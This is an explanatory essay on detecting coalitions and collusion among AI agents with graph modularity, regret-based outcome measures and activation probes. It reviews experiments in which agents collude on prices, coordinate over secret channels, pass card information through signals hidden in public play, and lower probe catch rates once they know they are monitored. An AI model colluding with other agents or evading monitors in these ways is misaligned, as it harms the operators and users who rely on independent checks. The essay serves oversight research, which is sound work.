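Murtuza listed pairs of edits made to the same page within 24 hours of each other and counted the pairs made by two different agents. He then shuffled the agents' names among the edits 2,000 times and counted again after each shuffle. The real count was higher than the count from any shuffle (p = 0.0005, the lowest value that 2,000 shuffles can produce), which suggests that agents tended to edit pages soon after one another.

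The result was worthless, because the program had discarded every pair of edits by the same agent before the test began. Suppose a page has three edits, the first two by agent A and the third by agent B. The program discards the pair made up of the first two edits and keeps the other two pairs, which are both by different agents. Shuffling the names may assign the first edit to B, and then the second and third edits form a pair by A alone. Shuffling can therefore lower the number of pairs by different agents but never raise it, so the real data always appear to show coordination.

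Murtuza noticed the error only because the output showed the same number, 2,286,667, for all pairs and for pairs by different agents. This kind of error is easy to make, because a program that draws an interaction graph normally discards pairs with the same agent on both sides, and it is natural to reuse its list of pairs for the test.

A few busy pages caused a separate problem. Almost every agent that visited the wiki edited pages such as the front page, which had 2,327 edits by 342 agents. Such pages dominate the list of pairs, just as popular tools do in a projection. There were 556,513 pairs in total, but only 27,162 remained when Murtuza left out the eight busiest general pages. Those eight pages, out of 2,655, accounted for about 95 per cent of the pairs.

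But the front page was also one of the places where the agents communicated most. Murtuza at first excluded the busy pages from the whole analysis, which removed many of the messages he was trying to count. He later excluded them only when testing pairs of edits and building networks, and kept them when counting messages.

The corrected test gave the opposite result, with agents following their own edits more often than chance predicts. Of the 27,162 pairs, 24,052 (88.6 per cent) were by different agents, compared with about 99.8 per cent if the 606 agents in the test had all edited equally often and at random. The result was the same whether Murtuza included every agent or only those with at least three, five or ten edits. He attributes it to agents building up long pages of links in a single session. He also warns that with so many agents, the test has limited power to detect moderate coordination.

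Yet Murtuza found that 4,320 of the 13,692 edits he analysed (31.6 per cent) passed messages between agents. His first search, for ordinary words such as "message" and "reply", had found only 33. He became suspicious when adding the front page did not change that number, so he read a sample of the edits to see what words the agents used. They wrote about a "relay", a "cohort" and a "timer", and often signed their posts.

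The figure of 4,320 depends on that list of words. Murtuza checked 132 of the matching edits and found at least one of the more reliable terms in each, which suggests that few matches were accidental. The check doesn't show how many messages the search missed, or whether another agent read the ones it found.

Another measure, which needed no word list, used edits that the edit history marks as restoring a page the moderator had deleted. Murtuza matched 62 of these edits to their authors, who had used 53 different names. Many agents therefore restored deleted material, though this alone doesn't show that they had agreed to do so.

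The sessions and the messages are compatible, because reading a page leaves no trace in its edit history. If one agent posts an answer and 50 others read it without editing the page, a graph of shared edits shows no contact between the writer and the readers. To draw edges from writers to readers, an analyst would need the wiki's access logs or the agents' records of the pages they opened.

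## Does a densely connected group behave as a coalition?

The 14 cryptocurrency accounts on Moltbook formed a near-clique, but we can't tell from the record whether they coordinated. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because dense links make a group a community but don't establish that its members behave as a coalition. Some theorists connect links to behaviour by treating links as a measure of what each agent wants. Experimenters have instead controlled what agents want, or whom they can see, and recorded what they do.

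### Community detection as a game

In a hedonic game, each player cares only about who else is in its group. A partition is stable if no player would gain by moving alone to another group or to a new group of its own. Felipe and colleagues interpret the Constant Potts Model as such a game, in which a node's payoff is the part of the model's score that comes from its own pairs. They prove that when a node moves, its payoff changes by the same amount as the score of the whole partition. If nodes move one at a time, and only when the move raises their own payoff, the total score therefore rises until no node can gain by moving.

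Modularity also fits this description, with a different payoff. If agent i is in group C, let its payoff be

uᵢ = Σⱼ [Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2L]

where j runs over the other members of C. This is the number of edges agent i has to the rest of its group, minus the number the null model predicts. When agent i moves, modularity changes by 1/L times the change in its payoff.

In the earlier example of two four-agent teams joined by one edge, agent 4 has three edges to its teammates where the null model predicts 1.38, so its payoff is 1.62. In the other team it would have one edge where the null model predicts two, for a payoff of −1. Moving would therefore lower its payoff by 2.62, and modularity would fall by 2.62 divided by the 13 edges, or 0.20. The first phase of the Louvain method repeatedly moves one agent at a time to a group where that agent's own payoff is higher.

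If every agent in a community would choose to stay in it, that is only weak evidence of a coalition, because this kind of stability is easy to achieve. Suppose we put all the agents in one group. Agent i's payoff is then kᵢ²/2L, which is positive if the agent has an edge. An agent on its own gets 0, so if every agent has an edge, nobody would leave, even if the graph is random. The four members of a team would gain by leaving together, but the definition considers only one agent leaving at a time.

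The payoff isn't the agents' real goal either. Agent 4 wasn't instructed to have more edges than the null model predicts. The analyst calculates its payoff afterwards, from messages it may have sent because its prompt required them. Moving agent 4 to another group in this game changes its label but not its edges, whereas an agent that left a real coalition would stop helping it. The game is a good way to study the algorithm, as Felipe and colleagues do, but it doesn't explain why agents interact.

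### When agents choose their own groups

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied a hedonic game in which payoffs come from the agents' skills instead of their links. Six agents, two each built on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, chose whom to work with on a question. The payoff formula averages the group's highest score in each of mathematics, factual knowledge and logic, subtracts a coordination cost of 0.15 × k^1.3 for a group of k agents, and divides the result equally among the members.

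In each round, the agents said whether they wanted to change groups, and one of those that wanted to move did. An episode counted as stable if nobody wanted to move by round 30. With a prompt that asked for preferences directly, 41.8 per cent of 400 episodes were stable. This rose to 58.4 per cent with a prompt to reason step by step, and to 73.2 per cent with a prompt that led the agents through each group's skills and costs. With the last prompt, agents also gave the same answer to a repeated question 86 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent when asked directly.

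These models date from 2024, so the percentages are of little use for judging current agents. They are also weak evidence that the groups served their members. By the paper's own formula and skill scores, each agent would get at least 0.51 by working alone but at most 0.20 in a pair, and larger groups do worse. The only stable partition is therefore six agents working alone. Yet in one episode that the paper describes as stable, a GPT-4 agent gave up working alone to join two others because it expected its mathematics to complement their factual knowledge. The researchers checked stability by asking the agents what they preferred, so the 73.2 per cent figure measures how often agents stopped asking to move.

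### A credit score that penalises communities

If coalitions do produce dense groups, a platform could use modularity to discourage them. Ghalme, Gujar and colleagues (2018), in *Design of Coalition Resistant Credit Score Functions for Online Discussion Forums*, considered forums where members earn credit for upvotes and might agree to upvote each other. Their model has an edge from agent i to agent j if i upvotes j. Normally this happens with probability pⱼ, which represents the quality of j's posts. Members of a coalition upvote each other with a higher probability, p. The proposed score for agent i is

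creditᵢ = upvotes received − βᵢ × (modularity of agent i's community)

where the modularity of a community is its own contribution to the directed version of Q, and βᵢ sets the size of the penalty.

If βᵢ is large enough, an agent's expected credit is provably highest when it doesn't join a coalition. For coalitions whose members always upvote each other, the proof covers forums of n ≥ 7 agents and coalitions of 3 to n − 4 members. If members upvote each other with a lower probability p that is still above 2/3, the proof requires at least 100 agents and a coalition of 4 to n − 4 members. It doesn't cover coalitions whose members upvote each other 60 per cent of the time.

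The result also assumes that the algorithm finds the coalitions and that agents cannot cheat in other ways, such as withholding upvotes from rivals. Ghalme and colleagues tested the first assumption on simulated forums of 50 agents with p = 0.7, using the partition with the highest modularity. The method made no errors for coalitions of 5, 10 or 15 agents. With a coalition of 3, it wrongly included 1.4 honest agents on average, and with a coalition of 45, it missed 12.4 members.

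A more serious difficulty is the size of the penalty. For p = 1, the proof uses

βᵢ = [2n²(n − 1)²/(n − 3)] × (1 − pᵢ)/p_min

where p_min is the lowest quality of any agent. Suppose 50 honest agents each upvote about a quarter of the others, so that each receives about 12 upvotes. The formula gives a β of roughly 770,000. If two of these agents happen to upvote each other and the algorithm puts them in a group of two, the group's modularity is only about 0.0017, but each of them loses more than 1,300 points. Ghalme and colleagues prove that honest agents would not be penalised if every agent received exactly the expected number of upvotes from each other agent. Real upvotes vary by chance, and modularity maximisation looks for groups where they happen to be concentrated. The paper does acknowledge that high penalties could leave agents with large negative scores and discourage them from taking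 part.

The theorem connects communities to coalitions because, in this model, only a coalition can make a group dense. Ghalme and colleagues point out that a set of excellent contributors could also form a community, and exclude this case by assuming every pⱼ is below 0.5. An operator of AI agents can't make a similar assumption, because assigned work routinely produces dense groups.

### Dense groups without a common goal

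In one experiment, Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and told them to look for vulnerabilities in 15 software projects and review each other's findings. Agents built on Mythos Preview found 266 vulnerabilities, and some specialised in particular types. Any specialists who reviewed one another's work would form a dense group in a graph of reviews just by following their instructions.

Frequent communication doesn't guarantee cooperation. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if nobody does. The agents could talk to each other, but they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. A graph of their messages could be as dense as that of a successful coalition.

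The most direct evidence on the effects of dense links comes from an experiment that set the network in advance. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026), ten identical agents played six games for 20 rounds each. The agents couldn't exchange messages, but each could see a summary of the group's last result and the past actions of the agents the researchers had linked it to.

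One study compared four networks with the same number of links. Three had a modularity between 0.10 and 0.19. The fourth, a "barbell" of two close-knit groups joined by a bridge, had a modularity of 0.45. The choice of network made no significant difference in two coordination games, where the agents gained by agreeing. But the barbell did worst in all three games where an agent's private interest conflicted with the group's.

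| Game | Best network | Barbell | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paying into a shared fund | 8,870 | 6,189 | 30% |
| Visiting a venue that is pleasant only when uncrowded | 163 | 110 | 33% |
| Paying into a fund that pays out only above a threshold | 3,567 | 3,110 | 13% |

The figures are the group's total reward, with later rounds counting for slightly less. In the sixth game, which was about exploring an unknown option, total reward differed by less than 2 per cent across the four networks.

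Ilami and Heydari also tested whether agents influenced the agents that observed them. They predicted each agent's change of action from its own last action, the average last action of the agents it observed, and the average last action of those it didn't. In five games, agents moved towards the actions of those they observed, but in the venue game they moved away, which makes sense when the aim is to avoid a crowd. The usual alternative explanation, that similar agents seek each other out, doesn't apply because the agents were identical and the researchers chose the links.

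This is good evidence that links can make behaviour spread, but it doesn't show that dense groups become coalitions. In the shared-fund game, it was mainly low contributions that spread, and the group earned most when no agent could observe another. The agents influenced one another but were collectively worse off, which is close to the opposite of advancing a common goal.

The researchers suggest that the agents in each half of the barbell reinforced one another's bad habits, and that too little information crossed the bridge to correct them. They don't attribute the losses to modularity alone, because the barbell also had more triangles than the other networks and behaviour spread through it more slowly. The experiment used only one small model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and 12 runs for each combination of game and network.

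### Coordination without contact

Agents can also coordinate without any direct link. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, rival sellers matched prices through a public listings board, which Anthropic describes as collusion.

Matching prices alone can't establish that a densely connected group behaves as a coalition. The experiment used a Bertrand game, in which buyers go to the cheapest seller. Competing sellers with the same costs should keep undercutting each other until their prices reach cost, where they would also match to the penny. The price level is therefore more informative than the match. Suppose every seller pays 10 for the product and charges 14. Any of them could win the whole market by charging 13.99, so if none does, they probably expect the others to respond. Anthropic does not give the price level for these sellers.

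An operator could investigate by making one seller cut its price. If the others cut theirs in response and later returned together to the old price, this would suggest they were enforcing an understanding. The test relies on how sellers react to one another, so it works even when the message graph has no edges.

### Agents that acted alike after separate training

Berg and colleagues provide the clearest example of agents that behave as a group without coordinating. They trained 12 small neural networks in three groups of four. Each group had its own fixed rule for turning a list of eight numbers into one of four actions, and each network learned its group's rule separately. The networks shared no parameters, sent no messages and received no rewards that depended on one another. After training, members of the same group chose the same action 98.4 per cent of the time when given the same numbers.

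The researchers then tried to recover the three groups in two ways. Clustering the networks by how often their actions agreed recovered the groups perfectly, with an ARI of 1.00. The other method used the networks' hidden states, which are the values computed in the middle layer. It weighted the edge between each pair of networks by the mutual information between their hidden states, meaning how much one reveals about the other. Dividing that graph gave an ARI of 0.22. (If this came from a single cut into two, as in the paper's main method, the ARI could be at most 0.52, because two groups can't match three.) Berg and colleagues conclude that monitoring behaviour would have raised a false alarm, which monitoring internal states avoided.

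However, the researchers gave all the networks the same numbers when measuring actions, but gave each network its own random numbers when measuring hidden states to exclude similarities caused by a common input.

| What the researchers compared | Same inputs for every agent | Separate inputs for each agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions | Three groups, ARI 1.00 | Not reported |
| Hidden states | Three groups visible | No clear groups, ARI 0.22 |

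Each network's hidden state depends only on its own input. If the inputs are independent, the hidden states must be too, whatever the networks have learned. The actions would also be independent, so clustering them should find no groups either. The contrast between 1.00 and 0.22 therefore comes from the choice of inputs and doesn't show that hidden states are a better guide than behaviour.

The same issue affects the experiments in which the method did find coalitions. In these experiments, another 12 networks earned rewards for choosing the same action as their group, with a bonus for matching a partner in that group. The method separated one group cleanly from the other two in four of five runs, and recovered all six pairs of partners in every run. When two networks swapped groups halfway through training, their rewards soon returned to the old level, but the graph of hidden states showed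 the new groups in all five runs.

Members of each group received a target that the other groups didn't see, and partners shared a second target. The networks had no other information about each other during an episode. Common inputs could therefore explain the groups, and even untrained networks would probably show some of the same pattern. After the swap, the two networks received their new groups' targets, which would change the graph even if they had learned nothing new. Berg and colleagues warn that mutual information doesn't distinguish interaction from common inputs, but their successful cases depend on common inputs, which only their control experiment removes.

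### Why those results don't carry over to modularity

Berg and colleagues divided their graphs with a method called the normalised cut. For groups A and B, with total strengths K_A and K_B and an edge weight of w between them, it looks for the split with the lowest value of

Ncut = w/K_A + w/K_B

There is a simple relationship between this and the modularity of the same two groups:

Q = (K_A K_B/2L²)(1 − Ncut)

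A split into two therefore has positive modularity only if its normalised cut is below 1. Minimising the normalised cut always produces a split, even in a graph where every edge has the same weight, so the analyst needs a separate rule for rejecting bad splits. Modularity maximisation can instead leave everyone in one group. In the control experiment, edges within the two groups found by the normalised cut were on average 1.01 times as heavy as edges between them. That split would have negative modularity, so modularity maximisation would correctly reject it.

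Modularity maximisation would reject a split that Berg and colleagues count as a success. They gave a language model, Qwen3-0.6B, prompts describing how Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave worked in two teams of two, and treated the model's internal states at the four names as four agents. The normalised cut found the teams in all five sets of prompts. But edges within teams were only about 1.09 times as heavy as edges between them, so the split had a modularity of −0.15. Splitting four agents into two pairs raises modularity only if the edges within pairs are more than twice as heavy as those between them.

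This test also falls short of detecting a coalition of agents, because its "agents" were word positions in one small model processing text about a team. When the prompt assigned people to teams but described them working with members of the other team, the split followed the team names. An operator who applied this method to real agents might recover only the team names in the agents' prompts.

### Were the behavioural groups false?

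Whether clustering the separately trained agents by their actions raised a false alarm depends on what the clustering was meant to detect. If a coalition requires coordination towards a goal of the group, these agents were not coalitions. They also fail the stricter definition of Berg and colleagues, which requires coupled internal states. By either definition, the ARI of 1.00 is a perfect score for recovering groups that were not coalitions.

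The groups were still real, because their members had learned the same rule. This matters if an operator asks four of these agents to approve a transaction and counts their votes as four independent checks. If one agent made a mistake, the others would nearly always make it too. Clustering by behaviour can reveal this risk, but the remedy is to use more varied reviewers, not to investigate collusion.

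The definition matters more for tacit collusion. Sellers that watch the same board all receive the same prices, so their internal states would be related whether they competed or colluded. If a researcher gave each seller separate prices to remove this effect, the sellers could no longer respond to one another, and any collusion would disappear too. Neither version of the measurement can show whether the sellers are colluding. That requires evidence about what the sellers do when one of them deviates, or about who gains and loses from their choices.

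### Measuring who gains

Nakamura and colleagues measure gains and losses directly. Their agents allocate hospital resources, software tasks or meeting times in simulations with an explicit score that everyone is supposed to maximise. An agent's regret is the most it could have gained by changing only its own choice. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of non-members minus the average regret of members. If members could each have gained 1 point by choosing differently, and non-members 3 points, the advantage is 2. A language model also rates the agents' messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

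The researchers gave two agents a secret channel and compared the results with a version in which all the agents used one public channel. They tested 19 models, first with ordinary cooperative prompts and then with prompts telling the two agents to maximise their joint reward.

| Prompt for the two agents | Models whose coalition advantage rose | Models whose message rating rose by at least 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
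| Ordinary | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Maximise your joint reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues interpret the first row as evidence that most models tend to collude when they have a secret channel. The count of 11 is weak evidence for this. If the channel made no difference and each model's advantage was equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more would rise about a third of the time. The count of 15 is much stronger evidence, since a count at least that high would occur by chance only about 1 per cent of the time.

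The correlation between a model's gains and how collusive its messages looked was slightly negative under both prompts, and the models with the largest gains weren't those whose messages looked most collusive. A monitor that reads messages would therefore often flag different agents for investigation than one that scores outcomes.

An agent's position in the system also mattered. In the hospital simulation, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared resources achieved their aims more reliably than coalitions of ordinary departments. Two agents joined by a single edge could do more harm than a clique of ten if one of the two controls the budget, and a density score doesn't measure this kind of power.

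### Separating secrecy from collusion

A private channel can help agents even if they have no improper aim. In one exchange under ordinary prompts, an agent told its partner which task it was taking and suggested that they avoid duplicating work. Such ordinary teamwork could reduce both agents' regret and so raise the coalition's advantage. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of an extra channel.

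A better experiment would vary the channel and the goal independently. Some pairs would have a private channel and a legitimate reason to use it, such as handling confidential patient records. Others would have the same channel and an instruction to benefit themselves at everyone else's expense. A third set would have an extra channel that everybody could read. A test that flags the honest private pairs as often as the colluding ones is only detecting private communication.

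It would be useful to test graph methods with the same control, in which honest agents also have a private channel. These agents may exchange as many messages as colluders do, and modularity maximisation would then place both pairs in communities. A detector that works only when all honest agents communicate in public would fail in most companies.

### Reading internal activations

Rose and colleagues use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. A probe gives each agent a suspicion score, and several formulas combine these scores into a score for the group. They trained the probes on committee discussions, covering 50 scenarios, in which some agents were instructed to collude. They then tested the probes without retraining on other tasks, including a blackjack game where agents shared information about the cards through signals hidden in public play.

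On the blackjack task, the best formula for each of four models had an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen collusive episode gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Language models that read the transcripts could not tell collusive episodes from honest ones without help. Even after seeing examples of the committee data, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 collusive games.

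An operator might not match these impressive results, because no formula was best on every task and the operator would have to choose one before knowing what kind of collusion to expect. The probes also transferred only partially to environments where agents colluded without instructions to do so. Even a probe with a high AUROC may not work well as an alarm. Rose and colleagues cite later work by Das and colleagues in which the probes still ranked episodes well when agents knew they were being monitored, but the share of collusion they caught at a fixed threshold could drop sharply.

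### Using communities to choose what to test

Nakamura and colleagues' measure requires the auditor to know who is in the coalition. The auditor could treat each community as a candidate and calculate its advantage, but this works poorly if a community is much larger than the coalition inside it. Suppose three colluders have a regret of 0, and everyone else has a regret of 3. The coalition's advantage is 3, but if modularity maximisation puts the three in a community of ten, that community's advantage is only 0.9. It would be sensible to test smaller groups inside each community too, particularly those that include an agent that controls shared resources.

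Because a community might have arisen by chance, the auditor should find the communities in one period and test them in another. Testing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. An auditor who runs independent tests on ten innocent groups at the 5 per cent level has a 40 per cent chance of wrongly flagging at least one. Testing each group at the 0.5 per cent level keeps that chance below 5 per cent.

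Probes allow a more flexible approach. One of the tests described by Rose and colleagues calculates a likelihood ratio for every possible group, which is how much more probable the activations are if that group is colluding than if nobody is. It then takes a weighted average:

Λ = Σ_G π(G) Λ_G

Here Λ_G is the ratio for group G, and the weights π(G) add up to 1. If the model of honest behaviour is correct and the auditor raises an alarm only when Λ reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent. This holds for any weights that the auditor sets before looking at the activations.

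With ten agents there are 1,013 possible groups. If they all have equal weight, a colluding group needs a ratio of about 20,000 to trigger the alarm on its own. Suppose modularity maximisation finds three communities, and the auditor divides half of the total weight equally among them. Each community then needs a ratio of only 120, while the other 1,010 groups share the remaining half and each need about 40,000. If the communities match real coalitions, the auditor needs far less evidence to detect them. If they don't, the required ratio only doubles, and the test can still detect a coalition whose members never exchanged a message.
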